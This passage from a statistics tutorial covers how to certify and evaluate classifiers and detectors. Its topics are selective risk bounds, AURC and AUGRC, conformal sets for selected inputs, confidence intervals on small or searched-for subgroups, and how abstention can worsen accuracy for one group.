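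The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so confidence need not be a calibrated probability. But a poor ranking can greatly raise the error rate at a given coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two confidence measures for one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's highest output probability, and the second was how little its output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first measure and more than 20% with the second.

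### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing the loosest threshold whose error rate on held-out data is within the limit can produce a true error rate above the limit, because this rule favours thresholds that had few errors in the sample by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated the rule with 200 held-out inputs and an error limit of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

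Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence measure, m labelled inputs that the classifier has not trained on, a target risk and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the inputs by confidence and use the confidence of the middle one as the first threshold.
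2. Count the inputs at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, x.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate, allowing a failure probability of δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each step halves the range still to be searched.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

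The bound is exact for counts of errors. With a failure probability of δ′ = δ/k, it is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summed over j from 0 to x

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, a sample with so few errors would have a probability below δ′.

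The proof treats the number of accepted inputs as fixed. The accepted inputs then behave like a random sample from all the inputs that the threshold would accept, so the bound applies to the selective risk. Each of the k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that at least one fails is at most k × δ/k = δ.

The published proof is a sketch that treats the k thresholds as fixed, but they depend on the labels, because the errors at one threshold determine which one comes next. A user can avoid this problem by listing the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. *SIFT* (2026), which checks the written reasoning of language models, does this with K fixed thresholds and a failure probability of δ/K for each.

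Suppose a detector makes 10 errors on 1,000 accepted inputs, an observed selective risk of 1%. If the user fixed the threshold in advance, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. If the threshold was one of ten candidates, each bound is allowed a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the upper bound rises to about 2.1%. Even with 1,250 candidates it would be about 2.9%, so trying many thresholds raises the bound fairly little when the sample is this large. A common normal approximation would give 1.5% for the single threshold, which is too optimistic. *SIFT* notes that this kind of approximation doesn't give a finite-sample guarantee.

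Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the correction by testing thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. The user can certify a threshold whose true risk is above the target only if the first such threshold in this order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. With a target of 2%, the detector above would fail under the ten-candidate correction, since 2.1% is too high. It would pass under this method if all the stricter thresholds had passed too.

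The order in which thresholds are tested must not depend on the labels, and the first threshold must accept enough inputs. Even with no errors, the user needs at least 149 accepted inputs to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 2%. A threshold that accepts only 50 inputs cannot pass, so starting with it would end the test immediately.

Certification can also reduce coverage considerably. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, the rule that used the exact bound with a correction for all 200 candidates never exceeded the risk limit. When the limit and the overall error rate were both 10%, it answered 54.5% of inputs, compared with 98.2% for the uncorrected rule. With a limit of 5%, it answered less than 1%. Looser bounds require more data. With the same correction and δ = 10%, certifying a limit of 10% takes 73 accepted inputs without an error under the exact bound and 380 under Hoeffding's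 inequality, a common alternative. A perfect detector tested on 200 labelled inputs therefore could not be certified using Hoeffding's inequality.

Larger samples allow much better results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. Their network was 93.5% accurate. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, with a target of 2%, a stronger network answered 59% of images when the correct label only had to be among its top five guesses, and 26% when its first guess had to be right. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules, where a wrong identification could misdirect a medical diagnosis.

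### Summarising the whole curve

A risk limit is useful for one detector at one threshold. Researchers who compare confidence measures across all thresholds often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the flawless detector, the AURC is the average of c/4, or 0.125.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that AURC gives far too much weight to errors with high confidence. At low coverage the detector answers few inputs, so a single error makes the selective risk very high. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derived the exact weight of an error, which is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with confidence no higher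 than the error's. The weight is 0.69 for an error at the median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile.

As a result, AURC can give the better score to a detector that makes more errors and whose confidence is worse at separating correct answers from errors. Suppose two detectors each answer 20 inputs, ranked from most to least confident. Detector A makes errors at ranks 1, 19 and 20, and detector B at ranks 10, 11, 12 and 13. The table includes the AUROC of confidence, which is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error.

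| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| B | 80% | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.090 |

B has a better AURC than A, even though it is less accurate and its confidence predicts its errors less well. Almost all of A's AURC comes from the one error at the top of its confidence ranking.

The last column shows the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which Traub and colleagues propose as a replacement. Generalized risk is the number of inputs the detector answers wrongly divided by the number of all inputs, including those it rejects. It equals selective risk times coverage, so it stays small when the detector answers few inputs. An error's weight in AUGRC is G, so an error at the 99th percentile counts only about twice as much as one at the median.

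AUGRC is also the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. The second input is either correct or another error. Adding the two cases gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC of confidence) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy when the detector answers everything. Better accuracy or a better ranking always lowers the result.

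Perfect and random rankings provide a check on the formula. With a perfect ranking, the AUROC of confidence is 1 and the formula gives ½(1 − acc)². This matches the area under the curve, since no errors appear until coverage reaches acc, and generalized risk then rises in a straight line to 1 − acc, forming a triangle with base and height 1 − acc. With a random ranking, the AUROC is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to ½(1 − acc). Generalized risk then rises in a straight line from zero coverage, forming a triangle with base 1 and height 1 − acc. For a detector with 90% accuracy, the area is 0.005 with a perfect ranking and 0.05 with a random one.

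The formula also works for the flawless detector. Its accuracy is 0.75 and its confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, so the AUROC of confidence is 0.722, as calculated earlier for scores in that range. The formula then gives 0.083, which matches the 1/12 obtained by averaging the generalized risk, c × c/4, over all levels of coverage c.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence measures on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC because its competitor made a few errors with very high confidence. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised the competitor partly for labelling mistakes. Neither metric certifies a detector in use, because both summarise performance across many thresholds and an operator has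 to choose one.

### Conformal sets and selected inputs

Instead of abstaining, a detector can report a set of possible labels, such as "deceptive", "honest" or both. Conformal prediction builds these sets from the scores of any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that uses n labelled inputs the model has not trained on. For each input, the user computes a misfit score that measures how poorly the true label fits, for example one minus the probability the detector gave that label. The user sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as a cutoff. The set for a new input contains every label whose misfit score is no larger than the cutoff.

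The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. The proof assumes the labelled inputs and the new one are exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 labelled inputs and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest misfit. The new input's misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

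This probability is an average over all new inputs, so the sets can be wrong much more often on the inputs that someone selects for attention. Suppose the user calibrates with the 1,000 inputs of the detector with four scores and sets α = 5%. The cutoff is the 951st smallest misfit, which is 0.50. Inputs with a score of 0.90 get the set "positive", those with 0.50 get both labels, and the rest get "negative". If new inputs have the same frequencies, 97.6% of the sets contain the true label. But for an operator who looks only at inputs with a score of 0.90, 10% of the sets are wrong, twice the 5% that α allows.

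The difference can be far larger in practice. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug candidates in which the nominal error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong.

The method fails because selection breaks exchangeability. An input selected for its high score is no longer comparable to a typical labelled input. Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by comparing the selected input only with labelled inputs that the same rule would have selected. They swap each labelled input with the new one and run the selection rule again. If the rule selects the labelled input in the new one's place, that labelled input joins a reference set. They compute the cutoff from the reference set alone. If the rule uses labels, they repeat the test for each label that the new input might have.

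For many rules there is a shortcut. If reviewers read the 20 highest-scoring messages out of 500, the reference set consists of the labelled messages that score above the 21st. The result is selection-conditional coverage:

P(true label is in the set | input was selected) ≥ 1 − α

where "coverage" refers to the set containing the truth, not to the share of inputs that the detector answers. The guarantee requires exchangeable data before selection and a rule that ignores the order of the labelled inputs.

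In the example, the reference set for an input with score 0.90 is the 70 labelled inputs with that score. Seven of them are negative, so the cutoff for α = 5% rises to 0.90 and the prediction set now contains both labels. This is less useful than "positive" alone, but that answer is wrong for 10% of these inputs, so 95% confidence in it was not justified. With α = 15%, the prediction set would contain only "positive". The method also needs enough data, because with fewer than 19 inputs in the reference set, the prediction set must contain every label to guarantee 95% coverage.

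A different guarantee limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected inputs whose sets are wrong. The share counts as zero when nothing is selected. Jin and Ren point out that when there is only one new input, this rate can be low even if the set is wrong every time the input is selected. If the rule selects the input 5% of the time, for example, the rate is only 5%.

### Rejected inputs, subgroups and shifted data

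A limit on selective risk applies only to the inputs that the detector answers. As Franc and colleagues note, the detector's predictions on rejected inputs can be arbitrary because they don't affect the selective risk. The detector with four scores can meet a 1% limit by answering only the 800 inputs with a score of 0.01. It calls all of them negative, so its TPR on the answered inputs is zero. It passes on 92 of the 100 positives, and whether the whole system finds them depends on the person or detector that receives them. Jin and Ren's guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that the rule didn't select, although a user could calibrate separately for those.

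The limit applies to the average error rate over all answered inputs, so the error rate within a group can exceed it. With a limit of α, a group that makes up a fraction a of the answered inputs can have an error rate as high as α/a. Selection-conditional coverage is also an average over the selected inputs. A user can make group membership part of the selection rule, so that the reference set contains only members of the group, but this leaves fewer inputs for calibration.

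Both guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the labelled ones, and abstaining makes the limit on selective risk more sensitive to changes in the inputs. If no event's probability changes by more than τ, the overall error rate rises by at most τ, as before. The selective risk can rise by τ divided by the detector's coverage, because the new errors are spread over fewer answers. If τ is 1% and the detector answers a fifth of its inputs, its selective risk can rise by five percentage points.

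If the change is known, users can sometimes correct for it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to give more weight to labelled inputs that resemble the new ones. This works when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. If the change is gradual, users can give more weight to recent data. How much the guarantee weakens then depends on the size of the change, which is never known exactly.

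Zhou and Wang tested what happens when new kinds of input appear. They simulated six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. When the calibration and test data both included all six groups, the exact bound with a 10% risk limit held in all 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the risk exceeded the limit in 27 trials, although δ allowed a failure rate of only 10%. They then set a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. This reduced the failures to one in 100 trials, but the detector answered only 2% of inputs instead of 62%. The method still had no formal guarantee for groups missing from the calibration data.

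## Confidence intervals on small and searched slices

A guarantee requires labelled inputs, and a slice contains only some of the evaluator's. The resulting uncertainty can be large, and searching for the worst slice increases it.

### What a small fixed slice can settle

Suppose an evaluator fixes a slice in advance, draws n inputs from it at random and counts the errors. The exact binomial bound from the previous section then applies without any correction. It is especially simple when there are no errors. A detector with a true error rate of b gets n inputs right in a row with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so the 95% upper bound is the b that solves

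(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

With 50 inputs the bound is 5.8%, and with 300 it is 1.0%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3", the shortcut that drug regulators use. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. The rule also works for a subgroup, with n as the number of patients in it.

When there are some errors, evaluators usually want a lower limit on the error rate too. The exact two-sided 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, allows at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side.

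| Inputs in the slice | Upper bound after no errors | Interval when 10% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1% to 32% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% to 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8% to 12% |

If a detector has an overall error rate of 5%, five errors in a slice of 50 do not show that it does worse there. They don't rule out an error rate of 20% either.

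These figures assume independent inputs. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers, which earlier researchers had used to compare speech-recognition systems. Averaging each speaker's snippets first made the intervals much wider, and the apparent evidence that race and gender interact in their effect on errors disappeared.

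### Why a 1% false-positive rate needs many negatives

With fewer than 100 negatives, a single false alarm puts the measured FPR above 1%. With 50, for example, the measured FPR goes from 0% straight to 2%. An evaluator who wants the TPR at an FPR of 1% with so few negatives must therefore set the threshold so that none of them raises an alarm.

The true FPR at that threshold varies widely between samples. With 50 negatives, it lies between 0.1% and 5.8% in 90% of samples. A detector whose scores follow bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, like the two compared earlier, has a TPR of 20% at a true FPR of 1%. At the threshold the evaluator chose, its true TPR could easily be anywhere from 6% to 47%.

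A test on 100 negatives can show a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, but the estimate is very imprecise. One false alarm in 100 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, and ten in 1,000 give 0.5% to 1.8%. Certifying an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 negatives with no false alarms.

### Intervals that cover too rarely

Many evaluators use a simpler interval based on the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval:

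p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

where p̂ is the observed error rate. Others use the bootstrap. They draw n inputs from the sample with replacement, compute the error rate, repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. If the sample contains no errors, both methods give an interval from 0% to 0%.

When the true error rate is 2%, 36% of samples of 50 contain no errors, and the Wald interval for such a sample contains only zero. A 95% Wald interval therefore contains the true rate only 64% of the time, a frequency called its coverage. A larger sample does not help if errors are correspondingly rarer. When the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no errors. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) warns against the Wald interval when either the sample or the rate is small.

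Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports lower coverage for Wald intervals in its simulations of right-or-wrong data, at 69% with 15 inputs, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. The bootstrap had about equally low coverage in those simulations, but on data from real evaluations its coverage was 86% with 15 inputs and 95% with 100.

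The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94% and 96% in the same simulations. The interval behaves roughly as if the evaluator had added two errors and two correct answers to the sample, which moves its centre towards 50% and keeps its width above zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example of a classifier that finds 88% of the positives. With 300 positives, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, so the choice hardly matters. With 30 positives, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

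Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. That is good advice for describing a result, but the exact interval is safer for a certificate. Its coverage never falls below 95%, whereas the Wilson interval's coverage can fall somewhat short at particular error rates.

None of these formulas applies to AUROC, because it is not a simple proportion. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for testing medical-imaging models on subgroups, uses DeLong's method, a standard approximation, for large groups. It switches to a different formula for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups with a perfect AUROC, where DeLong's intervals have very poor coverage.

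### Borrowing strength across subgroups

Slices defined by several attributes quickly become small. Herlihy and colleagues drew test sets of 5,000 from the records of American diabetes patients. In one set, 2,689 patients were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

The researchers drew their test sets from 73,988 hospital admissions, so they knew the true values and could check the intervals for six metrics of a model that predicts whether a patient will soon return to hospital. When they estimated the variance separately in each group, both the bootstrap and the normal approximation gave intervals that contained the true value much less often than the stated confidence level. A small group often has too few errors to estimate how much its results vary.

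To fix this, they assumed that each input contributes the same variance σ² in every group. They estimated σ² from all the groups together and gave a group of size n the variance σ²/n. Interval coverage then closely matched the stated level.

However, this result is an average over all groups. Pooling the variance is least reliable for the slices where the detector does worst, because the assumption fails for a group with an unusually high error rate. If the error rate is b, a single input's error has a variance of b(1 − b), which is 0.09 when b is 10% and 0.21 when b is 30%. If the pooled estimate is 0.09, the 95% interval for a group with 30% errors is about a third too narrow and has only about 80% coverage.

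Evaluators can also pool the error rates themselves, which statisticians call borrowing strength. A simple version, empirical Bayes, pulls each group's observed rate Z towards the overall mean m:

estimate = m + (Z − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across groups. Suppose m is 10%, τ is 5 percentage points and σ² is 0.09. A group with 6 errors in 25 inputs has an observed rate of 24%, and the estimate is about 16%. Its standard error falls from 6 points to 3.8. With 96 errors in 400 inputs, the observed rate is also 24%, but the estimate is 23%, because a large group provides enough evidence of its own.

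The method assumes that the groups' true error rates follow a bell curve around the mean. A group with a true error rate of 30% would be four standard deviations from the mean, which is almost impossible under that assumption. With 25 inputs from such a group, the estimate would average 18%, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about one time in ten. An evaluator looking for one exceptionally bad slice could easily miss it.

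Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, makes a more flexible assumption. It predicts each group's result from a baseline, adjustments for attributes such as age and race, and a further adjustment for that group alone. Fitting minimises

Σ (prediction for group − Z)² / (σ²/n) + λ · (sum of the absolute adjustments)

The first term sums over groups and gives large groups more weight. The second pulls adjustments towards zero unless the data support them. The researchers chose λ by testing predictions on held-out parts of the data. With λ = 0, the method returns the separate group estimates, so it can describe any pattern. In practice, each group's estimate draws most on data from groups that share an attribute with it.

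The method's point estimates were much more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals kept approximately their stated coverage while being up to 20% narrower than the pooled-variance intervals. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data. Because the estimates are deliberately biased towards the shared pattern, ordinary bootstrap intervals would have been too narrow, so the researchers used a special procedure to compute the intervals.

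An older method produced even narrower intervals, but they contained the true value much less often than stated. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *Model-based metrics*, fitting a statistical model to the detector's scores in all groups and calculating each group's AUROC or FPR from it. They also found the intervals overconfident, though only slightly. In their simulations, a model that left out real interactions between attributes estimated AUROC less accurately than a separate estimate from each group's own scores. They recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores in each group and using the separate estimate where the model predicts poorly. This check is hardest in the smallest groups, which have few scores.

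### The worst of many slices

All these intervals assume that the evaluator did not choose the slice based on its errors. Suppose an evaluator divides 5,000 inputs into 50 slices of 100, measures the error rate in each and reports the highest. If the true error rate is 10% in every slice, the reported rate will be about 17% on average.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 17 errors in 100 is 10.2% to 25.8%. This excludes the true rate of 10%, so an evaluator who treated the slice as if it had been chosen in advance would wrongly conclude that the detector does worse on it. Any one slice has a 2% chance of 17 or more errors, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the 50 slices has that many.

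The effect grows as slices shrink. The worst of 50 slices shows about 27% on average when each slice has 20 inputs, and about 12% when each has 1,000. The effect grows more slowly with the number of slices. Search software can easily consider 1,000 slices, and with 100 inputs in each, the worst shows about 21%.

Fresh data would reveal the mistake. On 100 new inputs from the apparently worst slice, the expected error rate is 10%.

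### Holding out data or correcting for the search

An evaluator who can't collect new inputs can split the existing ones, search one half for a bad slice and test that slice on the other half. Ordinary intervals are then valid, as they are with new inputs, however many slices the evaluator searched. But the intervals are about 40% wider, since the slice has only half as many inputs, and the search is less likely to find the right slice.

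The alternative is to use all the data and demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for many candidate thresholds, also applies to slices. With 50 slices and a 5% limit on the overall chance of a false positive, each test has a limit of 0.1%. A single fixed slice of 100 inputs needs at least 16 errors to show that its error rate exceeds 10%, or at least 21 after the correction. If the slice's true error rate is 20%, the correction reduces the chance of detecting that it exceeds 10% from 87% to 44%.

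In this example the correction is still better than splitting. Suppose one of the 50 slices has an error rate of 20% and the others have 10%. With 50 inputs per slice in the search half, the bad slice comes out worst only about 45% of the time. A test on the other 50 inputs then succeeds 56% of the time, so splitting succeeds about 25% of the time overall, compared with 44% for the correction. Splitting becomes more attractive when the search covers a huge number of slices or has no fixed list, as when an analyst looks through the errors for patterns.

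Sutariya and Petersen use a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni, which tests the strongest result at the Bonferroni level, relaxes the level slightly after each significant result, and stops at the first one that isn't significant. They also reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, they compare women under 25 only with men aged 25 or over.

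A less strict standard is often enough for deciding where to investigate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values of m slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k·α/m, where α is the chosen limit, and flags the first k slices. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used it with a 10% limit on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They searched data on 6,781 defendants for groups whose FPR was more than 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group aged under 25.

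*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers separate tests for flagging a possible violation, as here, and for certifying one. The formal test certifies that a group's disparity exceeds a tolerated amount, and in large samples it does so falsely at most 5% of the time. The most sensitive screening test catches more violations, but with the paper's settings it raises a flag 12.6% of the time when the disparity is exactly at the tolerated limit.

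### Bounds for every slice at once

Cherian and Candès also developed bounds that hold for all the slices on a list simultaneously. An evaluator can look at the results, pick any slice on the list for any reason and quote its bound without further correction.

The method needs labelled inputs that the model has not trained on, a list of slices and a performance measure that is an average over inputs, such as the error rate. For a lower bound, the version they recommend works roughly as follows:

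1. Compute the average in each slice.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset and compute the averages again.
3. For each slice, divide the increase in its average by σ̂/√n, where n is the number of inputs in the slice and σ̂ is the standard deviation across the whole dataset. Record the largest result over all slices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and let c be the value that 95% of the recorded results do not exceed.
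5. Subtract c·σ̂/√n from each slice's original average.

The largest deviation in step 3 is what a search for an extreme slice would find by chance, so c accounts for the search. The smallest slices vary most, so without dividing by σ̂/√n, they would determine the margin for every slice and make the bounds too wide to be useful for larger ones. For slices below a chosen share of the data, 1% in the paper's main example, the margin grows faster than 1/√n. Although the method uses a single σ̂, it doesn't assume equal variances, because the bootstrap reproduces how much each slice varies.

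Their main example uses conformal prediction to give a range for an unknown number instead of a set of labels. The ranges contain the true number 90% of the time, but only on average over all inputs. Each input has a value x between 0 and 5. The slices are all the stretches of x that begin and end at multiples of 0.1, for a total of 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275.

With 4,000 artificial data points, Cherian and Candès could state with 95% confidence that interval coverage was at least 80.2% in every stretch of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every stretch of length 2. The bound is higher for the longer stretches partly because they contain more data. Both bounds apply even to the stretch that looks worst in the data, but they don't show that coverage actually falls that low anywhere.

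A Bonferroni correction for 1,275 slices would need a margin of about 3.95 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for one fixed slice. The bootstrap can give a smaller margin than Bonferroni because many of the stretches overlap. Estimates from two stretches that share most of their data usually err in the same direction, so they give fewer chances for an extreme result than estimates from two separate slices.

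The stated confidence is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 inputs, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Few slices pass a demanding test when data are scarce. Of the slices that truly met a limit on prediction error in one simulation, the method certified 15% with 100 inputs and 74% with 1,600.

The list of slices can be infinite, but it can't include every possible subset, because one of those subsets would consist entirely of the detector's errors. The same thing happened earlier with very detailed attributes. Ranges of a variable, or combinations of ranges, satisfy the theory's conditions.

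Choosing a score cut-off from the results raises the same problem. Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, study medical trials in which researchers rank patients by predicted benefit and then look for the top fraction with the largest measured benefit. They constructed confidence bands that hold for every cut-off at once. In an example with 2,500 patients, these bands were on average 39% to 46% wider than ordinary intervals for groups of at least 5% of patients. An evaluator who picks a detector's worst score range after seeing the results also needs wider intervals, and the increase in this example is a fair indication of how much wider.

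### Labelling more of the uncertain inputs

Evaluators can enlarge a slice by labelling more inputs from it. This makes sense when the detector's errors are concentrated among inputs it is uncertain about, but the labelled sample then no longer resembles the population.

Suppose a detector has an error rate of 20% on the 10% of inputs where it is uncertain and 1% on the rest. Its overall error rate is

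0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

An evaluator who labels 500 inputs of each kind will find about 100 errors among the uncertain ones and 5 among the others. The naive error rate is 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5%, more than three times the true rate.

Weighting each labelled input by one divided by its probability of being sampled corrects the estimate. If the population contains 100,000 inputs, the evaluator labelled 500 of the 10,000 uncertain ones, a probability of 1 in 20, and 500 of the other 90,000, a probability of 1 in 180. Each labelled uncertain input therefore counts as 20 inputs, and each of the other labelled inputs counts as 180. With 100 errors in the uncertain sample and 5 in the other, the estimated number of errors in the population is 100 × 20 + 5 × 180 = 2,900, which gives the correct rate of 2.9%.

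Oversampling can also improve precision. Compared with a simple random sample of 1,000 inputs, splitting the same number of labels equally between uncertain inputs and the others lowers the standard error of the overall rate from 0.53 percentage points to 0.44. The standard error for the uncertain slice falls from 4.0 points to 1.8. But if the evaluator labelled 950 uncertain inputs and only 50 of the others, the standard error of the overall rate would rise to 1.3 points, because each error among those 50 would stand for 1,800 in the population.

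The two kinds of input have different weights, so a binomial interval for the pooled 1,000 labels would be wrong. A valid method is to calculate an upper bound for each kind separately, allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being too low. The exact bounds are 23.8% for the uncertain inputs and 2.3% for the others. Weighting them by population share gives an overall upper bound of about 4.5% with 95% confidence.

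The same weights work for other metrics. The weighted TPR is the total weight of the detected positives divided by the total weight of all positives. For AUROC, each pair of a positive and a negative gets the product of their weights. Weighting also allows a fair comparison of two detectors when one detector's uncertainty determined the sampling, because it recovers their performance on the whole population.

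The evaluator must know the sampling probabilities, and none of them can be zero. If nobody labels the inputs where the detector is confident, the evaluator cannot find the errors there by reweighting the sample. This problem is common in hospitals, where doctors may not follow up a negative result.

Results from a balanced test set need to be weighted before they can estimate performance on a population. Sutariya and Petersen built a balanced set of chest X-rays. For each of 11 labels, they sampled 35 positive cases from each of five racial groups, or all of them where there were fewer. The model's AUROC, averaged over the labels, was 0.79 on this set and 0.84 on validation data. They expected a drop because they had made the test set diverse and difficult. Some of the gap may also come from selection, since they had kept the version of the model with the best validation AUROC. The balanced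 set is well suited to comparing the racial groups, but its unweighted AUROC does not estimate performance on the hospital's ordinary mix of patients.

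## Experiments on abstention and subgroups

A detector can meet a limit on selective risk and still make many errors in one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) and summarise the paper on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

### Detectors that rely on a shortcut

The main example is a detector for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with effusion also show a drain, while most X-rays of patients without it don't. A detector trained on such images may learn to rely on the drain. It will then tend to miss patients who are still waiting for treatment, because they have fluid but no drain yet.

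Jones and colleagues chose five datasets in which models often learn shortcuts like this. They divided the X-rays into four groups by whether the patient had effusion and whether a drain was visible. They then raised the confidence threshold and tracked the worst group's accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Falls |
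| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Rises by at most 10 points, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion | Rises by at most 10 points, sometimes falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Rises by at most 10 points, sometimes falls |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Rises slowly |

The 10-point limit leaves out the lowest coverages, where few answers remain and the results are noisy. On MultiNLI, the worst group didn't reach 80% accuracy until coverage was very low. Average accuracy rose reliably on all five datasets.

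This is surprising because the worst group has the highest error rate, so it should have gained the most if abstaining removed errors equally well everywhere. But the confidence scores were especially likely to be too high on that group's errors, for both confidence measures that Geifman and El-Yaniv had compared on ImageNet.

The X-ray result probably overstates the problem in an ordinary hospital. Jones and colleagues selected the images so that drains and effusion occurred together even more often than in the original collection, which made the model more likely to rely on drains as a shortcut.

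### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each answer, which is its confidence if the answer is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A detector with confidence threshold τ drops every answer whose margin m lies between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is

P(m ≥ τ) / ( P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ) )

Suppose a detector receives 900 inputs from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 1.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. Confidence here is the distance from the decision threshold, so it can exceed 1.

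| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Average accuracy | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87.1% | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 84.4% | 91.6% | 97.4% | 24.1% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 94.5% | 99.1% | 17.8% |
| 1.5 | 46.9% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 12.5% |

Average accuracy rises by nine points while accuracy in group B falls by more than half. This happens because the odds of a correct answer at confidence t equal the height of the bell curve at t divided by its height at −t, which is e^(2μt) for a curve centred on μ. Higher confidence therefore makes a correct answer more likely when μ is positive and an error more likely when μ is negative, as in group B.

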